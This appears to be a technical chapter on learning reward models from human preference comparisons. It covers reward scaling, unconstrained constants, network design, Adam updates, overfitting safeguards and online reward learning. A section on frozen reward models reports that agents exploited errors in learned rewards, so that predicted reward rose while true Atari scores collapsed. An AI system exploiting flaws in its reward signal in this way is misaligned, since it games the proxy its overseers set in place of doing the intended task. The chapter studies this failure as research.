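If training stops early, the scale depends on the number of steps and the learning rate. A penalty on large weights, which Christiano and colleagues used, gives the scale a finite optimum because larger outputs usually require larger weights. Without the penalty, the loss on held-out labels can rise even though the network orders the held-out pairs no worse than before, because scaling up the rewards also increases the loss on the few pairs it gets wrong.

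### Choosing a size for the agent

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy has the highest expected return. But many learning algorithms have settings whose effect depends on the size of the rewards. The agents that Christiano and colleagues trained earned an *entropy bonus*, a small extra reward for keeping their actions varied, with a weight of 0.01 on most tasks. If the learned rewards become ten times larger, the bonus counts for a tenth as much relative to them, and the agent explores less. Larger rewards also weaken the relative effect of the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point.

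Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the network's outputs to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, which was 1 for simulated robots and 0.05 for Atari games. They called the Atari scale arbitrary and chose 0.05 because it let them keep the settings they used with the games' real scores. They noted that they could have adjusted the learning rate and entropy bonus instead. They also averaged the outputs of several networks, normalising each one first. Without that step, a network whose outputs were ten times larger than the others' would dominate the average.

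In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) repeated the normalisation every 100,000 agent steps, again to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the clips that judges had labelled. They chose the standard deviation by experiment and considered it important for stable training because deep reinforcement learning is "very sensitive to the reward scale".

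After every round of updates, Bewley and colleagues computed the network's reward for every step of every stored flight and divided the rewards by their standard deviation. Their agent needed this less than most, because rescaling the rewards did not change how it ranked action sequences. It simulated 20 sequences, kept the five with the highest predicted return and searched near those. They normalised mainly so that the network was treated the same way as the reward trees it was compared with.

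While the collection of behaviour is still growing, normalised rewards can change even if the network does not. For example, if the standard deviation over the stored steps falls from 5 to 4 as better flights are added, every normalised reward grows by a quarter. Bewley's group measured the standard deviation over everything collected so far, which makes these changes gradual.

Rescaling a learned reward also discards whatever the labels revealed about its scale. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies what a learner could infer from unlimited comparisons. If a Bradley–Terry judge compares segments of every length, the judge's error rates determine the reward of every possible step, including its scale. This result requires the noise to have exactly the assumed form and each pair to be compared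 many times. Real datasets meet neither condition, so discarding the fitted scale probably loses little information.

### A constant added to every step

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step raises the return of a trajectory with $T$ steps by $cT$. The gap between two trajectories becomes

$$G(\xi_A) - G(\xi_B) + c\,(T_A - T_B),$$

so the constant cancels only if both have the same number of steps. Take a flight with a return of −20 over 20 steps and another with −22 over 25 steps. The shorter one is better by 2, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a probability of 0.88. Adding 1 to every step changes the returns to 0 and 3. Now the longer flight is better, and the shorter one's probability is 0.05. The order flips at a constant of 0.4.

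If judges compare whole flights of different lengths, the loss depends on the constant and training can estimate it. Short clips are usually all the same length, so the constant has no effect on the loss, but the agent then uses the reward in full episodes whose lengths may differ. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of a grid where every move has a reward of −1. A reward of +1 per move fits equal-length clips just as well, but an agent trained on it will avoid the goal for as long as it can. In the paper's grid worlds, the summed-reward model failed catastrophically without a stopgap for this problem, with both human and simulated labels. The problem disappears if every episode has the same length or if the task never ends.

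Christiano and colleagues changed their tasks so that the agent never saw an episode end early. In the original robot simulations, an episode ended when the robot fell over. They let it continue and added a penalty for falling to the hidden true reward, which the network had to learn from comparisons. In Atari, they hid the end of each game from the agent, so that play looked like one continuous episode. They explained that an early ending gives away information about the task. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests that the undetermined constant may also partly explain why fixed-length episodes are so common in this research.

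Adding a constant to each step's reward is also easy to confuse with adding a constant to each return. Bewley and colleagues shifted their rewards to make them all positive or all negative, and wrote that this cannot affect predicted preferences. That is true if every return shifts by the same amount. Their network version shifts the reward at every step, which is equivalent in Follow and Chase, where all flights last 20 steps. In their third task, Land, a jet approaches a runway, and the episode ends when it passes the landing point or after 25 steps. Subtracting 2 from every step's reward there lowers a 25-step flight's return by 10 more than a 20-step flight's, so the shifted reward can disagree with preferences that the network had fitted.

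Skalse and colleagues describe another change to the reward that comparisons may not reveal. Suppose entering some region of the sky earned an extra 5 and leaving it cost 5. A flight that starts and ends outside the region would have the same return as before, however often it crossed the boundary. This is *potential shaping*, which assigns a number to each state and adds the next state's number minus the current state's to the reward at each step. If judges compare only whole trajectories from the start, such shaping can't be detected, even with unlimited labels. It leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so it is much less dangerous than a free constant, but it can affect how fast an agent learns because it changes when the rewards arrive. Christiano and colleagues suggested that better shaping might explain why robots trained on 1,400 simulated labels slightly outperformed robots trained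 on the true reward.

### Signs and the length of episodes

An agent normally receives no reward after an episode ends. It can therefore increase its return by prolonging the episode if every step's reward is positive, or by ending it quickly if every step's reward is negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these tendencies survival bias and termination bias. The paper studies a related method that learns a reward from demonstrations, but the same arithmetic applies to rewards learned from preferences.

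These biases can make a poor learner look good. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a test with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or go to the third and end the episode. Every step is worth +1 in one version of the task and −1 in the other. An algorithm that gives negative rewards to everything will do well in the −1 version even if it has learned nothing, but it will fail in the +1 version.

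Bewley and colleagues chose the sign of the rewards to suit each task. In Land, reaching the end early generally meant success, so they subtracted the highest reward in the stored flights, which left no stored step with a reward above zero. In Follow and Chase, where every flight has the same length, they subtracted the lowest reward instead, so that no stored step had a reward below zero. They described that choice as arbitrary, though in their experience positive rewards made the trees somewhat easier to read. Both shifts fix the sign only for stored steps, and a new step can still have a reward of the opposite sign.

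Even when the per-step rewards have the right sign, the size of the added constant can change which behavior is preferred. Suppose a hasty landing takes 20 steps at −2.0 each and a smooth one takes 25 steps at −1.7. The hasty landing has the higher total, −40 compared with −42.5. Adding 1.5 to every step leaves all the rewards negative, but the smooth landing now has the higher total, −5 compared with −10. Knowing that finishing is good tells the designer which sign to use, but not how many steps of delay a smoother approach is worth.

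*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) offers a more principled remedy, also for learning from demonstrations. It represents the end of an episode as a state that the agent stays in, and learns a reward for that state instead of assuming it is zero. For the two flights with returns of −20 and −22, the shorter could be padded with five "finished" steps worth 0 each. Adding 1 to every step, including the finished ones, then gives returns of 5 and 3, so the gap is still 2. To use this method with preferences, judges would have to compare some clips that include finished steps. Otherwise the labels would not constrain the reward for being finished relative to the rewards for flying.

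### A free constant for each prompt

A reward model for text usually gives one score to a whole response, so the number of words doesn't multiply the constant. But judges normally compare responses to the same prompt, and this leaves a separate constant free for every prompt. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

gives the same preference probabilities for any function $c$, as Zhao proves. One prompt's responses could score between 90 and 95 and another's between −3 and 2, with no effect on the loss.

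Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change which response scores highest. It also doesn't change the optimal policy under the usual KL penalty, because it multiplies the unnormalized probabilities of all the prompt's responses by the same factor, which cancels when they are rescaled to sum to one.

Some engineers fix the constant during training. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes a reward model for mathematical reasoning whose loss on each pair is

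$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) + \lambda\,\big(r(y_w) + r(y_l)\big)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the other, and $\lambda$ the strength of the added penalty. The penalty pulls the average of the two scores towards zero. It does nothing to fix the scale, since scores of 1 and −1 incur no penalty and neither do scores of 10 and −10. It also pulls a pair of excellent answers and a pair of poor ones towards the same average, which is a drawback if anyone later compares scores across prompts.

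People make such comparisons when they use a reward model to filter training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much the constant matters there. They took 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of responses with the highest reward scores. With the raw scores of six publicly released reward models, the selected responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting from each score the average score of 12 other responses generated for the same prompt changed no ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33.

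Three of the six models had learned from pairwise preferences, and they lost between 0.15 and 0.33. So the constants these networks learned carried useful information, although the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain them. This is probably because a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to recognise good answers to one prompt also raises the scores of good answers to others.

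Training directly on ratings can improve the constants. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models to predict rating differences within each prompt, and trained some of them to match the prompt's average rating too. At the larger size, the models that also matched the averages selected responses rated 0.12 higher, but ordered slightly fewer pairs correctly within a prompt (75.3% against 76.1%). It is unclear whether better selection leads to better language models, because a preliminary experiment showed no difference between those fine-tuned on data filtered with raw scores and those fine-tuned on data filtered with centred scores.

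Selecting responses by a fixed cut-off score is riskier than keeping a fixed share of them. For five of the six released models, a cut-off that kept 30% of responses in one half of the data kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% in a related dataset.

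## Network architectures and optimiser settings

The negative log-likelihood loss can train any network that maps a step of behaviour to a number. It doesn't determine the network's size, the choice of optimiser or when to stop training. In control tasks the networks have mostly been small, and research groups have often copied settings from one another.

Most of these networks are *multilayer perceptrons*. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called a bias and applies a simple non-linear function $f$. With two hidden layers, meaning layers between the input and the output, the reward for a feature vector $\mathbf{x}$ is

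$$\mathbf{h}_1 = f(W_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1), \qquad \mathbf{h}_2 = f(W_2\mathbf{h}_1 + \mathbf{b}_2), \qquad R(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_2 + b.$$

The usual $f$ is the *leaky ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, 0.01 in the networks of Christiano and colleagues. The plain ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a unit whose weighted sum is negative for every input has no gradient and stops learning. The small slope of the leaky version prevents this.

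The last bias, $b$, is a constant added to every step's reward. If all the flights have the same length, its gradient is therefore zero, and it keeps its initial value.

### Networks for robots, games and aircraft

For simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, which took the robot's observation and action at one step as input. With 30 inputs, as in Follow, this network has about 6,200 weights and biases. The researchers noted that a simpler model would have been enough, since the true rewards were second-degree polynomials of the inputs. They chose the more flexible network so that it would also work on tasks where nobody had a formula for the reward. With the same settings and 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

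Atari games needed a different design because the input was four successive images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Connecting every pixel to each of 64 units would take 1.8 million weights in the first layer. A *convolutional* layer instead slides small filters across the image and uses the same few weights at every position, so a filter that responds to a ball on the left also responds to one on the right. The Atari network had four such layers with 16 filters each. The filters were 7 pixels wide in the first layer, 5 in the second and 3 in the last two. They moved 3 positions at a time in the first layer, 2 in the second and 1 in the last two, which shrank the image. A layer of 64 units followed, and then a single output. If the filters never overhang the edge of the image, the whole network has about 64,500 weights, most of them in the layer of 64 units.

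Later work has adopted the network size used in *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), an algorithm that reuses an agent's past experience so that it needs fewer labels. Its reward model has three hidden layers of 256 leaky-ReLU units, or about 140,000 weights with 30 inputs. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that tests such algorithms with simulated judges, kept the design unchanged. Bewley and colleagues took the layers, the activation function and the learning rate from PEBBLE. Because both later projects copied PEBBLE, the agreement among the three is weak evidence that the size is right. Follow's hidden reward is linear, so 30 weights would be enough for it.

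Some groups have used other layer sizes. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used hidden layers of 128 and 64 units for three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a point, feeding a person and scratching an itch. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) used two layers of 256 units for a small home robot and scored each behaviour as a whole instead of step by step.

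| Work | Task | Input for one score | Hidden layers | Approximate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | Observation and action | 64, 64 | 6,200 |
| Christiano and colleagues | Atari games | Four images | Four convolutional layers, then 64 | 64,500 |
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | Simulated robots | State and action | 256, 256, 256 | 140,000 |
| Tien and colleagues | Simulated robots | State and action | 128, 64 | 12,300 |
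| Bewley and colleagues | Simulated jet | 30 features of a step | 256, 256, 256 | 140,000 |
| Dennler and colleagues | Signals of a home robot | 128 features of a whole behaviour | 256, 256 | 99,000 |

The counts include biases. Those for simulated robots assume 30 inputs, to make them comparable.

### Bounded outputs and averaged rewards

PEBBLE's network passes its output through the *tanh* function, which keeps the reward at each step between −1 and 1. This bound hardly limits how well the network can fit the labels. Clips last 50 steps in the walking and running tasks and 10 steps in the robot-arm tasks, so the returns of two clips can differ by up to 100 and 20 respectively. With a gap of 20, the predicted probability that the higher-return clip is preferred is already within about two billionths of 1. The bound does prevent the reward scale from growing without limit.

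A narrow output range is awkward when a task has rare, severe penalties. In Chase, the penalty is 100 for flying below the safe altitude and 1 for each unit of distance from the ideal. A network with an output range only 2 wide can either keep this ratio, giving each unit of distance a penalty of at most 0.02, or shrink the altitude penalty relative to the distance penalty. Bewley and colleagues left the output unbounded and rescaled it after each update.

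Whether the step rewards are summed or averaged also affects their scale. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, fit a separate reward model for each of up to 100 simulated users who want a robot to move in different ways. They train with the same Bradley–Terry loss, but use the average reward over a 25-step clip. If every step of one clip scores 0.1 higher than every step of the other, the summed gap is 2.5, which gives the better clip a probability of 0.92. The averaged gap is only 0.1, which gives 0.52. For clips of equal length the two versions can express the same preferences, but the averaging network needs step rewards 25 times larger to give the same probabilities. Averaging is therefore unsuitable with a tanh output, which would limit the averaged gap to 2 and the probability of any choice to 0.88. Kim and Choi standardise the rewards after training instead.

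### Learning the features first

Dennler and colleagues' network is an extreme case because it had to learn one person's preferences from very few labels. Their robot, Kuri, helped people find things around a room and signalled what it was doing with on-screen videos, sounds and head movements. No short list of features describes what people like in a head movement, so the researchers trained a separate network to produce the features before they collected any rankings.

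The training data for this first network came from 25 people who had designed signals for the robot. Each browsed lists of up to 100 options and tried out the ones that looked interesting. Dennler's group assumed that the options a person tried had something in common, as did the options the person ignored. Training took two options $A$ and $P$ from one of these groups and a third, $N$, from the other. If $\Phi$ is the feature network and $\alpha$ a chosen margin, the loss is

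$$\max\big(\lVert\Phi(A)-\Phi(P)\rVert^2 - \lVert\Phi(A)-\Phi(N)\rVert^2 + \alpha,\; 0\big),$$

plus the same expression with $A$ and $P$ swapped. It reaches zero once the odd one out is farther from each of the pair, in squared distance, than they are from each other, by at least the margin. The researchers called the method CLEA, after the paper's title.

Another 42 people each completed ten rankings of five behaviours. Each ranking yields ten pairs, so each person supplied about 100. The researchers trained a reward network for each person on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. They used the Adam optimiser with its default settings, batches of 16 pairs and 60 passes through the training data, which comes to about 300 gradient steps for a network with 99,000 weights. The loss treats each ranking as ten separate labels, which could carry up to 10 bits, but five items have only 120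 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 6.9 bits.

Dennler's group added a penalty on the squared size of the predicted rewards, with a weight of 0.01, to stop the rewards from growing too large. If the penalty is 0.01 times the sum of the two squared scores, and the network has only one pair to fit, the loss is lowest when the scores are about 1.7 and −1.7, which gives the preferred behaviour a probability of 0.97. Without the penalty, the scores would keep moving apart. The penalty fixes the zero point as well as the scale, because raising both scores equally increases the sum of squares.

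The reward network was the same for every set of features, so differences in accuracy came from the features. For videos and sounds, the network predicted unseen choices best with features from CLEA combined with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress each behaviour and reconstruct it. For head movements, features from a random, untrained network did about as well as any. The researchers also fitted linear rewards with several numbers of features for each kind of signal, and some version of CLEA matched people's favourites best in 13 of the 15 combinations of signal and number of features. With so few labels per person, learning good features from other people's behaviour can matter more than the details of the reward network.

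### One update of the aircraft baseline

Bewley and colleagues update their network after every flight, as soon as the oracle has compared the new flight with a few earlier ones. The update repeats these operations 100 times:

1. Draw a mini-batch of 32 labels at random from all the labels collected so far.
2. Run the network on every step of both flights in each pair. In Follow this means 40 feature vectors per label, or 1,280 for the batch.
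3. Add up the 20 rewards of each flight to get its return.
4. Turn each gap in returns into the probability of the oracle's choice, take minus the logarithm and add up the 32 losses.
5. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to every weight, and let Adam take one step with a learning rate of 0.0003.

For one label in such a batch, the network's 20 rewards might add up to −3.1 for the preferred flight and −2.6 for the other, for example. The gap is −0.5, so the model gives the oracle's choice a probability of 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. *Backpropagation* applies the chain rule backwards from the output through the layers to calculate how each weight affected the 40 rewards. This label pushes the weights towards higher rewards on the preferred flight and lower rewards on the other, with a strength of 1 − 0.38, or 0.62. The other 31 labels push on the same weights, sometimes in the opposite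 direction, and the gradient is the sum of all 32 contributions.

Plain gradient descent would multiply this gradient by the learning rate and subtract the result. Adam adjusts the step for each weight $\theta$ separately:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, $v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is steady, the fraction is close to 1 or −1, and the weight moves by about 0.0003 whether the gradient is large or small. If the gradient keeps changing sign, $m$ stays near zero and the weight barely moves.

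Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient, so summing the 32 losses has almost the same effect as averaging them. Under plain gradient descent, the gradients shrink as the network becomes confident, which slows the growth of the reward scale. Adam partly compensates for this shrinkage, so the network's outputs can keep growing at a faster pace, which is another reason to rescale them.

A hundred optimiser steps in the same direction move a weight by about 0.03. A common scheme initialises the weights of a layer with 256 inputs between about −0.06 and 0.06, so a single update of a hundred steps can change the network considerably.

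### Early labels get most of the training

The algorithm spreads its budget of 1,000 labels over 200 flights, or about five per flight. The first few flights get fewer because they have few predecessors to be compared with. Each update makes 100 × 32, or 3,200, label draws however many labels exist, so it draws each label an average of 64 times when there are 50 labels and 3.2 times when there are 1,000.

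The imbalance builds up over a run. If we assume for simplicity that every flight brings exactly five labels, a label from the tenth flight takes part in 191 updates and is drawn about 1,950 times in total. A label from the hundredth flight is drawn about 450 times. One from the last flight is drawn 3.2 times on average and has a 4% chance of never being drawn. The first 5% of the labels receive about 20% of all draws, and the second half of the labels about 15%.

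These counts overstate the influence of the early labels, because drawing a label again usually changes the network little once it predicts that label well. But the early labels mostly compare poor flights, since the agent has barely begun to learn. The last labels show which of two good flights is better, and the network has the fewest chances to learn from them.

The first updates are also the most likely to overfit. With 50 labels, each drawn 64 times, and 140,000 weights, the network can come close to memorising the comparisons, and the agent then uses it to plan the next flight. Bewley's group had a related problem with their reward trees, which kept poor early solutions when each tree was grown from the previous one, so they regrew the tree from scratch after every flight. They don't reset the network, so each update starts from weights shaped by the early fit. The network should still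 recover from a poor early fit more easily than a tree that keeps its first splits, because gradient descent can revise all the weights at once.

A fixed number of passes through the data would treat the labels more evenly within each update. The 60 passes used by Dennler and colleagues would make 3,000 draws with 50 labels, close to the aircraft baseline's 3,200, but 60,000 draws with 1,000 labels. Repeating them after each of 200 flights would make the later updates take almost 20 times as much computation. It would also fit the early labels even more often, since every update would include 60 passes through them. Dennler and colleagues trained each network only once, so neither problem arose. For PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues specify neither a batch size for the reward model nor a stopping rule, so anyone who reimplements it from the paper has to choose both.

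### Guards against overfitting

Christiano and colleagues used several safeguards against overfitting, which means fitting the quirks of the training labels at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Their Atari runs needed some protection because they reused each label many times. The training program processed about one label for every ten steps the agent took. Over 50 million steps, that is about five million label draws, or roughly 900 for each of 5,500 labels. The program also went through the first 500 comparisons 200 times before the agent began to learn, because an agent that starts with an untrained reward model may learn a bad policy and never recover.

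The most basic guard against overfitting is to keep some labels out of training and measure the loss on them. Christiano's group trained three networks per task and held out $1/e$, or about 37%, of the labels for each. This share comes from the *bootstrap*, which gives each network a slightly different dataset by drawing $n$ times at random from $n$ labels and putting each label back after drawing it. Some labels are drawn several times and others are never drawn. The chance that a particular label is never drawn is $(1-1/n)^n$, which is very close to $1/e$ when $n$ is large. With 700 labels, each network therefore trains on about 440 different ones and leaves about 260 for validation. Only about 5% of the labels are missing from all three samples.

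The researchers used the held-out labels to tune an *L2 penalty*, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss and so favours smaller weights. They adjusted the multiple during training to keep the validation loss, measured on the held-out labels, 10% to 50% above the training loss. If the training loss is 0.30 and the validation loss is 0.60, the ratio of 2 indicates overfitting, so the penalty goes up. If the losses are 0.50 and 0.52, the ratio of 1.04 suggests that the network could fit the data more closely, so the penalty goes down. The rule makes memorisation hard. If the training loss fell to 0.01, the validation loss would have to be below 0.015, which it never would be with inconsistent human labels. The penalty would therefore rise until the network fitted the training labels less closely.

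The Atari reward model also used *dropout*, which sets a random half of a convolutional layer's outputs to zero on each training pass. This prevents the network from relying on one combination of filters that happens to identify a few training clips, so it has to use many filters. The model combined dropout with batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's outputs to a standard mean and spread across the mini-batch.

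The final reward is the average of the three networks' normalised outputs. Averaging helps to the extent that the networks make different mistakes. If each network's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{3}\right).$$

Averaging three networks reduces the variance by two-thirds if their errors are independent, but by only 13% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Training each network on a different bootstrap sample lowers the correlation, but it doesn't remove an error that all the labels share. PEBBLE also averages three networks, to make reward learning more stable. Christiano's group also used disagreement among its networks to help choose which clips to show people.

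To handle changes in the agent's behaviour in Atari, Christiano's group kept only the last 3,000 labels and looped over them continuously, so that new labels still had enough influence once the total became large. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the program had discarded the oldest 2,500. The aircraft baseline instead keeps its oldest labels in the pool, so they are drawn the most times. Discarding old labels has a drawback too, because the network may lose what it learned from them about why the early behaviour was bad.

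### Softened labels and wrong answers

Christiano's group assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the influence of mistaken labels on the reward model. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tested a version of this on a simulated two-legged walker, using 500 labels from a judge who was wrong 10% of the time, and found only marginal gains.

The B-Pref test used label smoothing, which may explain part of this result. It changed the label from 1 to 0.95 for the winner and from 0 to 0.05 for the loser, and left the prediction unchanged. Christiano's group instead changed the prediction from $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$. With smoothed labels, each comparison pulls with a strength of $0.95 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the judge's choice. If the judge clicks the wrong button when the true gap is 6, the mistake pulls with a strength of 0.95, almost as strongly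 as without smoothing. With the altered prediction, it pulls with a strength of 0.04.

Label smoothing mainly affects labels that the network already predicts well. Once $p$, the predicted probability of the labelled choice, exceeds 0.95, the gradient reverses and brings the two returns closer together. The loss for a single pair is lowest when the returns differ by log 19, or about 2.9, so smoothing limits the reward scale but offers little protection against wrong labels. Using an ensemble doesn't solve that problem either. PEBBLE averages three networks, and in B-Pref it still often performed poorly when the judge made mistakes.

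### What the lean baseline leaves out

The aircraft baseline uses none of these guards. Bewley and colleagues train a single network on every label they have, without a validation set, a weight penalty or dropout, and they don't correct for random answers or discard old labels. They wanted to match the training procedure for their reward trees as closely as possible, so that only the type of model would differ. The conditions were also favourable, because in the main experiments the oracle never contradicted itself and engineers had helped to reduce each step to 30 relevant features.

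There is less evidence for the individual safeguards than their wide use suggests. Christiano and colleagues say that their additions helped in early experiments, and they tested versions without the ensemble and without the L2 penalty. But their discussion of the results stresses other changes. Performance suffered badly when they collected all the labels at the start of training, and they saw large differences when people compared single steps instead of clips. Removing the ensemble also meant they had to choose clips at random, so that test changed two things at once.

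With human labels, a validation set is probably the first safeguard to restore, because without one an engineer can't tell whether the others are needed. Early on, it leaves little training data, since holding out 37% of 50 labels leaves only about 32. It also tests only behaviour like that in the dataset. Tien and colleagues trained networks on 52,326 preferences, and the networks predicted 93% to 98% of unseen preferences correctly, about the same accuracy as in training. Agents that maximised the learned rewards still performed badly, because the networks had learned to reward the wrong features.

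## Training the reward model and the agent together

A reward network is most reliable on behaviour like the clips in its training labels, and an agent that is learning soon stops behaving that way. Most control experiments therefore keep collecting labels while the agent trains. This is called online reward learning, and it repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts for a while. The reward network scores each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores.
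2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour.
3. A person or an oracle chooses the better clip in each pair, and the program stores the answers.
4. The reward network takes some gradient steps on the stored labels.
5. The agent carries on from its current policy, now with the updated rewards.

The timing varies widely between experiments. Christiano and colleagues ran the agent, collected preferences and fitted the reward model at the same time, with each process passing its results to the next. Ibarz and colleagues alternated these steps over 500 rounds of 100,000 agent steps each, and kept the reward network fixed within each round. Their human judges answered in batches about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds. In the aircraft experiments, the whole cycle repeated after every flight.

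People see only a small fraction of what the agent does. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips covered at most 275,000 steps, about 0.6% of the 50 million in a run. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing for one run cost about $25. They concluded that cutting the number of labels much further would save little.

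### Two moving targets

In online reward learning, the reward model's training data and the agent's goal both change during training, and each change affects the other. The data are normally fixed in supervised learning, as is the goal in reinforcement learning.

Suppose that in Follow, the formation-flying task, the agent's early flights never come near the reference jet. The labels can then show that closer is better, but not how to fly once the jets are close. The reward model still assigns a reward to every close-range step by extrapolating from distant ones, so when the agent gets close, it maximises predicted rewards that haven't been checked against any comparisons.

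New labels can correct those rewards, but the correction changes the agent's goal. Many agents learn a *value function*, an estimate of the total future reward from each state or action. Estimates learned under the old rewards are wrong under the new ones. The agent may also have settled into one way of flying and explore too little to find behaviour that earns more under the new rewards. Christiano and colleagues saw this risk in the algorithm they used for robots, and the only setting they adjusted was its bonus for varied actions.

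### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues first tested the loop on eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk or balancing a pole on a cart. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Learned rewards made training less stable, though average performance was similar. Depending on the task, it took between one and two times as many human labels as simulated labels to get the same results. The four-legged robot, however, did considerably better with human labels, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

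The results on seven Atari games were mixed. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on simulated labels matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward, even with 3,300 labels. On Seaquest and Qbert they got near that level but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never reached it. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels did about as well as those trained on the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as those trained on 3,300 simulated labels.

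Qbert and Enduro were exceptions to this pattern. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, it outperformed the same algorithm trained on the true score. An agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car, so it learns little from the true score. People, however, preferred clips that showed any progress towards overtaking.

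The results from human feedback are less certain than those from simulated feedback because each comes from a single run. One of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks. Contractors worked at uneven rates, which may have concentrated the labels on narrow stretches of the agent's behaviour. Progress on one robot was irregular because a contractor did not keep to the schedule.

### Collecting all the labels at the start

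Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time, using simulated labels. In one test, they collected every comparison at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, and its rallies repeated the same sequence of shots forever. Presumably an untrained player often loses points but rarely wins them, so the network learned about only half of the game. Human error can't explain the failure, because the labels came from a program that made no mistakes.

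A frozen reward model can fail even when its labels don't come only from a bad player. Ibarz and colleagues took reward networks from their most successful runs, trained on labels from every stage of learning, and froze them. They then trained new agents from scratch on the frozen rewards. The new agents did not do significantly better than agents trained online in any game, even though a finished reward model should make the task easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the network overrated.

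The frozen networks had been trained on clips of good play, but only from one agent's learning process. A new agent learns differently and can find errors that the first agent never reached. In online training, behaviour that exploits these errors appears in the clips once it becomes common, and the judge prefers other clips. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance of this kind during online training, especially with noisy labels, but lasting exploitation only with frozen rewards. Online labels therefore correct errors after the agent has begun to exploit them, which is acceptable in a video game but would be more worrying with a real aircraft.

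A fixed dataset can also cover a wide range of behaviour from the outset. Kim and Choi built one from ten policies trained to run at various speeds, each saved at nine stages of training, plus random behaviour. They fitted standard reward models to this pool and collected no data online. Training the agents was still difficult because some users' reward models were much harder to maximise than others from the same starting policy. Starting from a policy already trained for another user raised average satisfaction to between 1.2 and 2.1 times that of the best alternative method.

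In another test, Christiano and colleagues trained the network to predict each clip's true total reward instead of learning from comparisons. Comparisons carry less information, but they worked much better on the robots, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

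### More labels early, fewer later

To get a usable reward model early and still cover later behaviour, Christiano and colleagues collected labels throughout but at a falling rate. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. After that, the labelling rate was proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000},$$

where $T$ is the number of time steps so far. The rate halves after two million steps and falls to a third after four million.

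Ibarz and colleagues used 500 initial labels and 6,300 more over 50 million steps, and they replaced the two million in the formula with five million. Under this schedule, about 1,800 of the 6,300 labels fall in the first tenth of training and about 1,600 in the entire second half. Neither group compared its schedule with a constant rate, so the evidence supports spreading the labels out but not this particular schedule.

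### Coping with a changing reward

An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from behaviour that the current policy has just produced, then discards it. It therefore never learns from outdated rewards, which is why Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms of this type. But these algorithms need a lot of experience because they use each step only briefly.

An *off-policy* algorithm keeps past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly. If the buffer also stores the rewards, they go out of date whenever the reward network changes. For example, if an early network gave a certain kind of step a reward of −1 and the current one gives it −3, the agent learns from a mixture of two reward functions, and steps recorded early have higher rewards than identical steps recorded later.

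In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues kept the rewards in the replay buffer up to date by recomputing them for every stored step after each update of the reward network. This relabelling markedly improved performance on a task where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk. Three years earlier, Ibarz and colleagues had achieved the same effect by leaving rewards out of their buffer and computing them with the current network each time the agent drew a batch.

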